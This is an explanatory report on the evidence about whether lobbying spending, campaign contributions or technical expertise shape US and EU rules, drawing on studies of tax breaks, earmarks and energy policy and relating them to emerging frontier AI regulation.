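# Does lobbying money or technical expertise change regulation? The evidence, and what it implies for frontier AI rules

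## How rules are made and what lobbying is

Lobbying is direct communication with public officials or their staff to influence a public decision. Companies, trade associations, unions, charities and universities all lobby, some through their own employees and some through firms they hire. The money they spend on this is called lobbying expenditure. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether that money changes the rules governments make, and how much the technical knowledge of lobbyists and other advisers changes them. The argument has come up again as lawmakers in California, New York, Brussels and Washington work out the first rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

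### What US law counts as lobbying

Congress requires lobbyists to register and report, but it defines lobbying much more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, a "lobbying contact" is a spoken or written communication to certain officials, on behalf of a client, about legislation, a regulation, a federal programme or contract, or a nomination that needs the Senate's consent. These officials are members of Congress and their staff, the President and the White House offices, and the upper and political layers of the agencies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), members of the Senior Executive Service, the top managers of the civil service, are not covered unless they also hold one of those posts. A meeting with the career official who is drafting a regulation is therefore often not a lobbying contact.

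The definition excludes testimony to a congressional committee, comments on a proposed regulation, published articles, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. A person counts as a "lobbyist" only if they make more than one contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time working for that client, over three months, on lobbying activities. Research counts as a lobbying activity only if the author intends it, at the time, for use in contacts. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

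An engineer who testifies, files a long technical comment and answers a committee's written questions may not have lobbied in the legal sense, and her employer's published lobbying spending may include none of this work. Much technical policy work (supplying officials with research, draft rules, standards or staff expertise) does not appear in the spending figures. This is one of several reasons why influence is hard to measure.

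### Lobbying expenditure and campaign money

A campaign contribution is money given to a candidate or party for an election, and federal law caps the amount. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and a political action committee (PAC), the fund through which a company or other group contributes, may give at most $5,000 (Federal Election Commission, *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*, 2025).

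Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat candidates, but they may not give money to candidates or parties. They date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations could spend without limit on elections if they acted independently of candidates. An appeals court then held in *SpeechNow* that individuals could give without limit to committees that only spend independently. The Federal Election Commission's *AO 2010-11* (2010) applied both rulings to a committee named Commonsense Ten, and let it take unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions. Super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

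Newspapers and voters tend to lump all this together as "money in politics". Furnas, LaPira and Brock (2025), in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs*, an article in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*, checked how often the same organisation both lobbies and contributes. They matched federal lobbying reports against campaign-finance filings from 1998 to 2018. In 1998, 9,076 organisations were active in one way or the other: 64% only lobbied, 24% only contributed, and 12% did both. A decade later there were 15,729 active organisations, and 10% did both. Over the whole period the figure was 3,427 organisations, or 6.3% of the total. (That total includes about 7,500 organisations that registered but did nothing; without them the share is about 7%.)

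Most organisations that lobby have no PAC. The few that both lobby and contribute through a PAC are large, and they account for roughly three quarters of all lobbying expenditure. They spent an average of about $403,000 a year each on lobbying, against $64,000 for organisations that lobbied but did not contribute. Their contributions averaged only about $31,000.

Furnas and colleagues counted only contributions from organisations and their official PACs, not those that chief executives or hired lobbyists made in their own names, so the real overlap between lobbying and contributing must be somewhat larger. They also meant to exclude super PAC spending, but one of the biggest givers they name, Restore Our Future, was a super PAC. Even so, most groups that lobby have made no contribution of their own, contrary to the popular picture in which groups routinely pay with a contribution and then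 send in a lobbyist.

### How a rule gets made in Washington

Before a rule binds anyone, it has to get onto an agenda, be drafted and pass, and officials then have to put it into effect. In Congress, attention is scarce at the start. Any member may introduce a bill, which the chamber then sends to the committee that handles the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The committee chair chooses which bills get a hearing and which get a "markup", the meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. Fewer than 3% of the bills introduced in a Congress become law, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Federal Legislative History Research*, and most never get past committee.

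A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so a minority can hold a bill up. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The President may veto it, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. This process favours the status quo, the policy already in force, because a new law must get through every step and its opponents can block it at any one of them.

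A bill's wording takes shape before it reaches the floor, when fewer people are involved. Members' staff draft bills with help from nonpartisan attorneys, the committee chair normally picks the text that goes to markup, and staff hold informal briefings alongside the public hearings. It is much easier to move a threshold or narrow a definition at this stage than on the floor. State legislatures follow a broadly similar process, with a governor in place of the President.

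Congress often leaves the details to a federal agency, mainly because agencies have technical staff. The agency then writes a regulation with the force of law. The usual procedure is notice and comment, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out its steps:

1. The agency publishes its proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
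2. Anyone may send written comments, typically for at least 30 days.
3. The agency must review the comments, and may change the proposal.
4. It publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and a response to the comments. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews significant rules before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. Officials there examine the estimates of costs and benefits and check that the rule fits the President's preferences. Afterwards, people harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its powers. A well-documented comment therefore has some weight that a letter to a senator lacks, because opponents can argue in court that the agency ignored it. Agencies can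 skip notice and comment when they issue guidance instead of binding rules.

Lobbyists try to influence rules both while a law is being written and after it passes. In their editorial *Lobbying in comparative contexts* (2024), Newmark and Nownes report a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which 73% of the Washington lobbyists who responded had lobbied the legislature and 65% the executive branch. They add that in many countries a good deal of influence comes after a law has passed.

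### How a rule gets made in the European Union

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. Others can ask it for a proposal, but Commission officials decide whether to write one, and they first assess its likely economic, social and environmental effects. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Both must approve a law under this "ordinary legislative procedure", which the Council says is used for around 95% of EU laws.

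Parliament hands the proposal to a committee, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur. Under the rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2025), the rapporteur prepares the committee's report on the proposal and presents it to the full chamber. The other political groups may appoint "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow the proposal's progress and look for compromises. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points before ambassadors and then ministers take up the proposal.

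Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the remaining differences in closed meetings called trilogues. Del Monte (2025) counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing for Parliament's research service. Of the 415 laws completed in that term, 118 needed no trilogue, so the others averaged a little over three each. Parliament and the Council agreed on 86% of the laws at first reading, the earliest stage at which they can agree.

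The rapporteur leads Parliament's negotiating team. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise text, and staff deal with many of the technical questions in separate meetings. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks, though the team must report back to its committee. The committee's text is also hard to change. Del Monte reports that committees adopted 187 negotiating mandates at first reading during the term. Members challenged 20 of them in the full Parliament, and every challenge failed. An interest group that persuades a rapporteur early can therefore influence a text that members rarely reopen. After a law is adopted, the details are often settled in technical standards, codes of practice and decisions by the Commission and national regulators.

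### Inside and outside, expert and political

Most of the activity described so far is inside lobbying, which means seeking influence through private contact with officials, such as meetings, briefings and draft text. Outside lobbying goes through the public, using media coverage, advertising, petitions or constituents' calls. Some of it only rallies people who already agree, while mass persuasion aims to change what large numbers of people believe or how much they care.

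Officials also need expert information, about how a rule would work and what it would cost, and political information, about what voters want and how they would react. Different people are good at supplying each. A staff member drafting a reporting threshold for AI developers needs to know how much computing power a training run uses, while the legislator she works for may care more about whether constituents will notice the vote. Expert information usually reaches officials by the inside route and political information by the outside one, but a lobbyist can bring a private poll to a meeting and scientists can publish an open letter.

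Whether groups bring money or expertise, they first get access, the opportunity to be heard. Access may or may not lead to influence. Showing influence requires knowing what the official would have done without the lobbying, which nobody observes directly.

A lot depends on salience, which is how much attention the public and the media pay to an issue. It can differ sharply between parts of a single law. A bill may be on the front page for weeks while hardly anyone outside the affected companies reads the clause that decides which companies it covers.

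Researchers disagree about what changes policy, and four views have serious support. The first is that spending rarely decides the outcome, because the status quo is hard to shift and each side, meaning all the groups and officials who want the same result, usually includes some with money and some without. The second is that money does influence policy, but mainly in narrow matters such as a tax clause or an exemption, where few people are watching and nobody objects. The third is that technical information matters most, because officials short of time and staff need it and give those who provide it influence over the text in return. The fourth is that public attention decides, because once enough voters care about an issue, officials follow them regardless of what lobbyists have spent or know.

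## The view that spending rarely decides the outcome

The strongest evidence that spending rarely decides policy comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and three other political scientists (2009). They wanted to know how often lobbying works on ordinary issues as well as famous ones, so they worked out who stood on each side of 98 federal policy issues and followed the issues for four years to see who got what they wanted. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a handful of issues, or at votes in Congress, and most issues never reach a vote.

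### Choosing the 98 issues

Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists work on, so the researchers built their sample in stages. They started with the disclosure reports for 1996, in which 5,907 organisations listed 49,518 issues, and drew organisations at random, with each one's chance proportional to the number of issues it had listed. They then interviewed a staff lobbyist at each organisation about the most recent issue the lobbyist had worked on. Many wanted to discuss a more interesting issue, but the interviewers steered them back. An organisation with 100 issues was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an organisation with one, but each of its issues then had only a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. These two effects cancel, so an issue's chance of selection depends on how many organisations are working on it.

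The issues included permanent normal trade relations with China, the commercial trade in bear organs, and a workers' compensation dispute over the difference between a "boat" and a "ship". Between 1999 and 2002 the team conducted 315 interviews with lobbyists and officials, asking each who else was involved and what they wanted. People could be on the same side without working together. The team counted 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40% of whom were government officials. Sixty issues had two sides, 16 had only one, and 22 had three or more. The team also looked up each organisation's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and assets, and how many of its lobbyists had recently been officials.

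The researchers first approached 173 lobbyists, and 75 refused, some because they preferred not to talk about a pending matter. The researchers also left lobbyists for hire out of this first round, since many would have needed a client's permission to speak. If people decline to discuss the quietest deals, the sample contains too few of them.

### What happened to the issues

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 17. After four years the figures were 58, 13 and 27. The often-quoted finding that about 60% of lobbying campaigns failed comes from those 58 issues and applies only to campaigns for change, because anyone defending existing policy on them won. When policy did change, the change was usually significant.

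The campaign to repeal the federal telephone tax had money, popular support and no organised opposition, but it failed. Congress created the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War, and by 1999 it stood at 3% of phone bills. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish it, including the telephone companies, consumer organisations and groups representing Mexican-Americans, whose long-distance bills were high. Their lobbyist was a former White House counsel. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ran out. A late attempt to attach the repeal to a spending bill failed when the President vetoed that bill for other reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the repeal died in committee.

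A commentator at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that four years may be too short a window and suggested that the success rate might have passed 50% over a longer period. Baumgartner and colleagues give this some support in a note, which mentions that six more issues saw significant change after their study period. One was the telephone tax. Federal courts ruled against most of it, and the tax authority stopped collecting that part. If all six came from the 58 unchanged issues, the share without change falls from 59% to 53%. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since gone back to the 98 issues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, to ask whether the winners are still the winners and whether business groups have gained on citizen groups. The abstract of that conference paper gives no results.

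### Comparing the richer side with the poorer one

Corporations in the sample reported spending an average of about $1.05 million on lobbying over six months, compared with about $178,000 for citizen groups. Corporations also had more than twice as many allies among party leaders and White House officials, but this greater access did not bring them many more wins. The team compared the sides on each issue and counted how often the side with more of a given resource got its way. Baumgartner (2008) gave a second version of the count in a set of class slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a few months after the team submitted the book manuscript.

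| Resource | Side with more of it won (manuscript) | Side with more of it won (slides) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying expenditure | 52% of 64 issues | 52% of 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Membership | 53% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Recent officials among the lobbyists | 55% of 40 | 63% of 35 |
| Mid-level government allies, such as committee chairs | 56% of 55 | 60% of 48 |
| High-level government allies | 45% of 31 | 78% of 23 |

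The money rows are close to 50 percent in both versions. The figure for high-level allies differs between them. Baumgartner left ties out of the second version, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the number of wins rose from 14 to 18. He or his colleagues must have recoded some cases.

The 52% success rate is also fairly imprecise, because with a sample of 64 issues it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 64%. Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the split ought to be 80/20, or at least 60/40. Their data rule out 80/20 but not 60/40.

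They also combined ten measures of money, staff and size into one index for each side. The index's correlation with success after four years was 0.08, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success (0.08 squared is 0.0064). In the synopsis of the published book, Baumgartner and colleagues state the general result more cautiously, saying that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

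These numbers are probably too low because US disclosure reports do not break spending down by issue. The researchers instead used each organisation's total lobbying expenditure over six months, so a drug company that spent almost everything on Medicare would be counted as spending the same total on a small dispute about something else. This kind of noise weakens any correlation that exists.

The effect of money looks larger when the team controls for other factors and measures each side's resources relative to its opponents'. For defenders of existing policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the chance of success after two years from 76% to 94%. For challengers, the same move raised the chance of at least modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

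The authors call these effects modest, and they do explain little about who wins. But for a company with $100 million at stake, a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth $15 million in expectation, so it can still be worth paying for. A single donor can't easily pay for a move from the 20th to the 80th percentile, though, because the percentile measures the resources of everyone on one side relative to those of everyone opposing them.

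One side had a large financial advantage on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had it on seven and won six. Challengers had it on 12, and policy changed on five of those (42%), about the same as the 41% rate across all 98 issues. A large advantage therefore did not visibly help challengers, though it may have helped defenders. The authors, however, take both results as signs that the wealthier side tends to win when resources are unbalanced.

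The President's position mattered much more. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of preserving it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, but only a 29% chance when it was. Challengers' chances fell from 24% to 6% if the administration opposed them. Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, which would exaggerate the difference, but the gap is far bigger than any the team found for money.

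They also found no significant link between salience and change. In the raw counts, though, policy changed more often on salient issues, with changes on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high salience and on 21 of the other 64. The authors warn that reporters and officials may pay more attention to an issue once change looks likely.

### Rich and poor on the same side

One reason money and success are so loosely connected is that rich and poor organisations are often allies. The correlation between an organisation's lobbying expenditure and that of its allies was only 0.17. When drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over prices, both wanted more federal money for AIDS drugs, the companies put in $5,000 each and the activist groups $500 each. Allies win or lose together, so if wealthy organisations are spread over both sides, an organisation's own wealth is a poor predictor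 of whether it will win.

The money may still have mattered. The telephone companies paid for the whole campaign against the phone tax and the consumer groups gave it a public face, and either contribution might have been useless without the other.

Legislators seem to notice who is in a coalition even when it has little money behind it. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on water, energy, farming and other subjects that climate change affects. California suits this research because the state publishes both which bills lobbyists work on and which groups have written to a committee for or against a bill. Businesses and trade groups did most of the lobbying. Citizen groups sent more letters than any other kind of organisation.

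For each bill, Cohen and colleagues built an index that rises with the number of supporters who are not regular lobbyists and with the variety of groups they come from. Variety is scored lower when most supporters come from one kind of group. If six of ten letters come from oil and gas companies and one each from four other kinds of group, the bill gets credit for 2.5 kinds instead of five. About 60% of the bills got through committee, and those with more varied support did so more often, even after the researchers allowed for the amount of lobbying. The link was strongest on bills that well-established groups had lobbied little or not at all. Cohen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lorenz, who studied more than 4,700 bills in Congress and found that a coalition's diversity mattered more than its size or money.

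The letters may not have moved the committees, since a sensible, uncontroversial bill would attract varied support and pass anyway. The lobbying records also don't show whether a lobbyist was for or against a bill, so the adjustment for lobbying is crude. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bill needs the support of a well-funded lobby.

### Opponents respond

Sides with more resources also tend to face opponents with more resources. In the 98-issue study, the correlation between the two sides' resources on contested issues was 0.44 where policy did not change and 0.40 where it did. In the fight over trade with China, opponents of the deal had the House Democrats' entire vote-counting operation working for them, but they lost because the other side had the White House, three former presidents, a large part of American business and the Republicans in both chambers.

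Groups decide how much to spend based on the stakes, their opponents' actions and their own chances of winning. So spending is highest where the outcome is in doubt. A defender who feels safe may spend nothing, and in a simple comparison of spending and winning it then looks like a group with little money that won. On 17 of the issues, nobody mobilised to defend existing policy.

Counting allies can narrow even a very large gap in resources between opponents. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, opposed allowing generic AIDS drugs in Africa without the patent holders' consent. ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists or paid staff, supported it. Other citizen groups sided with ACT UP while PhRMA had few allies, so the gap between the two sides was much smaller than the gap between the two organisations, though the drug companies still had more resources. Congress dropped the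 provision allowing the generics, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

### Large privilege, small effect of new spending

Existing policy already reflects earlier fights. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans. For decades banks lent the money and charged for it while the federal government carried the risk, because banks had organised better than students. When Congress reopens the subject, there is no particular reason to expect the next change to favour the banks again, because they already have most of what their strength can get them.

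Baumgartner expressed this in his slides as an equation in which policy equals power plus a random disturbance. The change in policy then equals the change in power plus the change in the disturbance. Power hardly changes over a few years, so changes in policy over that time are mostly noise, and researchers who compare them with the level of power should expect to find no relationship.

In an invented example, loan policy sits on a scale from 0, where students get everything they want, to 100, where banks do. Banks spend $8 million a year on lobbying and student groups spend $2 million, and policy settles at the banks' share of the total, which is 80. Random events move it a few points each year, say to 83, then 78, then 81. A researcher who records which side won each year's change will find that the banks win about half the time, even though policy stays about 30 points to the banks' side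 of an even split.

If the banks add $1 million and nobody responds, their share rises to 9/11 and policy moves to about 82. If the student groups then add $250,000, the banks' share falls to 9/11.25 and policy returns to 80, so the extra million has bought the banks nothing. But if the banks stopped lobbying altogether, they could lose all 80 points, though in reality they would lose them slowly because laws are hard to change. So the banks are right to keep paying, even though a study of who wins each round would find that money has no effect.

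The argument assumes that policy has had time to settle and that the balance of power is stable. Those assumptions fit frontier AI badly, because governments are only starting to write rules for it. The lack of a correlation between spending and outcomes in mature fields like student loans is therefore weaker evidence about spending on a first law than about spending on later amendments. The advantage of the status quo should carry over to AI more easily. It protects those who are content with no law until one passes, and then protects those who like the law.

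The authors think that specialists also help to keep existing policy in place. Each issue has a community of officials, lobbyists and professionals who already know the facts, and when somebody makes a new argument, the others quickly point out what it omits. They say policymakers in Washington have too much information and too little attention to give it. This weakens the view that technical information brings influence, at least in fields where dozens of experts already work.

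Money may have more influence on which issues come up than on how they are decided. The organisations whose lobbyists named the 98 issues were significantly richer than the others involved, and none of the issues concerned the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits. Baumgartner and colleagues regard this as the more serious bias. They could not measure its effect on policy, because a sample of the issues lobbyists are working on leaves out those that nobody lobbies on.

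### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why contributors give so little if they can buy policy. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that contributions were still small relative to the stakes, even after three decades of growth in campaign budgets. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in the 2000 elections, when the government spent about $134 billion a year on defence procurement. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, which at face value is a return of about $26,000 per dollar.

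Returns like that would normally attract more money until they fell, but this has not happened. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and that only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000. They argue that most giving is a form of political participation, which people do because they care and can afford to. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the nearly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of roughly $115 each. Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on whether contributions change legislators' votes and found that only one study in four supported the idea. Once they allowed for differences between legislators and between their constituents, little connection remained.

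This is good evidence against the belief that contributions routinely buy votes, but weaker evidence about lobbying, which costs more. Baumgartner and colleagues put federal lobbying at about $2 billion a year, compared with about $500 million in interest-group contributions per two-year election cycle. The sugar figure is also an average. If $192,000 was enough to save the subsidy, spending another $192,000 would have gained sugar producers nothing, so it made sense to stop there. Ansolabehere and colleagues allow that a market for policy may exist in certain niches, but they do not believe it determines most policy.

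The 98-issue study is poorly suited to finding such niches. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) counted the groups lobbying on 137 randomly chosen issues. The busiest 5% of issues drew more than 45% of the lobbying, and the quieter half drew less than 3%. Because the 98-issue study favoured issues in proportion to the number of lobbyists on them, its sample would mostly contain issues on which lobbyists face opponents. It also leans towards Congress. The researchers acknowledge that they rarely reached the lawyers and engineers who deal with agencies on small regulatory matters, although agency officials played a prominent part in 80% of their issues. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that agency decisions may not attract the broad, mixed sides that Baumgartner and colleagues found.

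The unit of study matters too. If a lobbyist said she was working on the farm bill, the researchers recorded what happened to the bill as a whole. A company that got one paragraph of it rewritten would not be counted as a winner, yet economists have found very large returns to lobbying on provisions of that size, particularly in tax law.

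## The view that money pays where few people are watching

The case for money is strongest when the goal is a single provision. Most campaigns for a new national policy fail, but a company that wants one paragraph in a tax bill needs much less to go right, and often nobody else in Washington has a reason to object. Economists measure the result as a private rate of return, which is the payer's gain from lobbying, minus the cost, divided by the cost. The gain depends on what the payer would have received without lobbying, and published returns differ widely largely because researchers treat this counterfactual differently.

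### Tax breaks

In the early 2000s, US companies owed tax of up to 35% on profits earned abroad, but only when they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily let them bring it home at a rate of about 5%. They had to disclose in their audited accounts how much they brought back, so outsiders could estimate the provision's dollar value to each company, which is rarely possible.

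Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared the companies' tax savings with what they spent on lobbying and found a return of more than $220 for every $1. The drug company Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying for the tax break and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

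This is a poor guide to what the next company can expect, because it comes from a campaign that succeeded and the whole saving is attributed to lobbying. Congress might well have passed some corporate tax cut anyway. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, describe how the World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and the EU began charging a 5% tariff in March 2004 that was due to rise by one percentage point every month. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, an election was coming, and lobbyists competed over what to do with the money. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple and Intel, formed a coalition to ask for the tax holiday. Exporters with no profits abroad asked for a deduction for domestic manufacturing instead. Congress granted both requests.

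Chen and colleagues also tried to get a better estimate by using only the increase in each company's political spending over the previous two years. Of that increase, they used only the part they could predict from the politics of the member of Congress to whom the company had historically given most. A company with a conservative ally should need to spend less to get a tax cut, since the ally already favours it. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier figure. They say their method gives an upper bound.

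Even $32 is hard to interpret as a return on lobbying. Every company with profits abroad got the same low rate, whether or not it had lobbied. An extra $1 million spent on lobbying by one company could increase its savings only by making the law more likely to pass, which would have helped all the others too. Companies with more money abroad had both more to gain and more reason to lobby, and the adjustment probably doesn't fully account for this. Stephen Mazza, who co-wrote the original study, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether returns like these are normal, because the direct benefit is usually impossible to estimate.

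*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) covers all US companies with public financial statements, rather than one famous success. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year had a lower effective tax rate, the tax paid as a share of pre-tax profit, the next year. For the average company that lobbied, 1% more spending went with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. That can only hold for small changes, because at that pace a 25% increase would lower the rate by 12 to 40 points, and the top of that range is more than the whole 35% tax. Companies also choose when to lobby, and one that is reorganising to cut its tax bill may hire lobbyists and accountants in the same year. The cost to the government looked modest, which may be one reason why nobody fights these tax breaks.

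### University earmarks

An earmark is a sum that legislators write into a spending bill for a named recipient. Universities can get research money this way without peer review. They are unusually good subjects for a study of lobbying because the bill states how much money they get, nearly all their lobbying is for earmarks, and researchers can use rankings to control for quality (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002, *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*). Universities also can't fund PACs or organise grassroots campaigns, so lobbying is almost the only political tool they have.

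The data cover 2,382 institutions from 1997 to 1999. The few that lobbied spent an average of about $126,000 a year and received earmarks averaging $1.92 million, or about $15 per dollar spent. But legislators give some universities money without being lobbied, and the return on lobbying depends mostly on whether a university's own senator or representative sits on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills. In the 2002 version of the study, universities with a senator on the committee received an average of $11 to $17 for each dollar of lobbying, those with a House member on it received $20 to $36, and the return for the rest was about zero.

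The published estimates were smaller. de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) found that 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmark money to universities with a member on the House committee and 3.5% more to those with one on the Senate committee. For an average university among those that lobbied, spending an extra $12,600 on lobbying would bring in roughly $54,000 to $67,000, or $4 to $5 per dollar. Universities without a committee member may have gained something, but many of the estimates for them could not be distinguished from zero.

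A few changes in committee membership provide similar but less consistent evidence. When Senator Faircloth of North Carolina lost his seat in 1998, universities in the state lobbied much harder the next year, but their earmarks fell by half. Arizona's earmarks rose by 41% after one of its senators joined the committee, with no increase in lobbying. Arkansas is an exception, because its earmarks rose after its committee member retired.

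The main weakness is that the estimates ignore competition between universities for the same funds. Research on local governments is another reason for caution. The published version of *The Returns to Lobbying* reports no overall link between their lobbying and the earmarks they received. It uses changes in house prices to predict which local governments would lobby, since many hired lobbyists when they expected to lose property tax revenue. By contrast, one newspaper calculated that 44 local governments got $18.41 in earmarks for each dollar they paid a single lobbying firm, according to a summary of the paper.

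### A small change in the odds

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) best explains how lobbying money can pay well while rarely deciding the outcome. Kang examined all 538 energy policies that appeared in ordinary (non-appropriations) bills in the Congress of 2007–2008. She followed each policy from bill to bill, so a failed bill doesn't count as a loss for a lobbyist whose policy passed in another. For example, one bill with a solar energy tax credit died, but Congress later put the credit into the bank bailout law. Only 5 of the 445 bills passed, but 45 of the 538 policies (8.4%) became law.

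Kang grouped the main companies and trade associations into coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable coalitions, then estimated a formula for how their spending changes a policy's chance of passing:

p = (π + b × S) / (1 + b × S + c × A)

π is the chance of passage if nobody lobbies. S is the supporters' spending, with each coalition's spending raised to the power 0.29 before adding, so each extra dollar has less effect than the one before. A is the same for opponents. The weights b and c are tiny, and the opponents' weight is about 24 times the supporters'. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points.

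The coal coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied, and Kang estimates that the average policy was worth $802 million to it. To break even, lobbying had to change a policy's chance of enactment by 0.036 percentage points, or about one in 2,750. A change of 0.054 points would be worth $433,000, a return of 49%. Kang's estimate for coal is higher, at 146%, because it averages over policies that differ enormously in value and allows for how rivals would have reacted if coal had not lobbied. Returns for the four coalitions range from 137% to 152%.

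The next table uses Kang's estimates for a coalition lobbying alone. The dollar values assume the policy is worth $802 million to the coalition and leave out the fixed cost of starting to lobby.

| Spending | Rise in the odds of a favoured policy with no chance | Value | Fall in the odds of an opposed policy certain to pass | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $40,000 | 0.120 points | $963,000 |
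| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $136,000 | 0.399 points | $3.2 million |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $401,000 | 1.191 points | $9.6 million |

A supporter who spends $66,000 doubles its money, and one who spends $3 million loses most of it. The formula implies that such a supporter should stop at about $31,000. This partly answers Tullock's question of why there is so little money in politics. The first dollars are very profitable and the later ones are not, so a high average return does not mean that donors would profit from spending more. A donor who earns a 146% return cannot get the same return by spending ten times as much.

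The odds move much more for opponents, but the gap disappears when Kang tries a different formula. Other research gives some support for the gap. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports research on the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

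A positive return is partly built into Kang's method. Disclosure reports don't show spending per policy, so Kang assumed that each coalition spends on a policy until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Combined with a power of 0.29, that rule implies a gain of about $3.50 per dollar spent (1 divided by 0.29), before fixed costs, whatever the policy is worth, which is why the four returns are so alike. The estimated values are also uncertain, with a range for coal of $195 million to $5.3 billion. Encouragingly, Kang's estimate for policies that directly affected the renewable coalition was $770 million, close to the $736 million average for 27 policies, most of them for renewable energy, for which the bill authorised a specific sum.

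Pollsters had asked the public about 293 of the 538 policies in Kang's study but not about the others, which were often too technical. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether money had more effect on the policies that pollsters left out.

Share prices give another estimate of what lobbying is worth. In January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and the scrutiny that followed made lobbying harder for everyone. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) found that a company that had spent $100,000 more on lobbying over the previous three years lost about $1.2 million more in market value around the plea, or $12 for each extra dollar spent. Some of the fall may reflect fear of scandal, and the paper found signs that part of lobbying's value came from unethical practices. Grotteria's *Follow the Money* found that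 shares of companies that lobby heavily return 6–8% more a year, which he explains as compensation to shareholders for political risk.

### Access and connections

None of these studies shows what happens between the payment and the provision. For contributions, the best evidence is an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in those districts, all of whom had given to campaigns. The organisation randomly chose whether to tell each office that these members were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the office was told.

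Randomisation rules out the usual objection that donors get meetings because they already agree with the legislator or know them. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that the donors were ordinary people, and they think big donors must get meetings even more easily. But an office may treat a donation as a sign that someone votes and organises neighbours, as well as a sign that they have money. The experiment also didn't track what legislators did after the meetings, so it can't show whether any of them acted differently.

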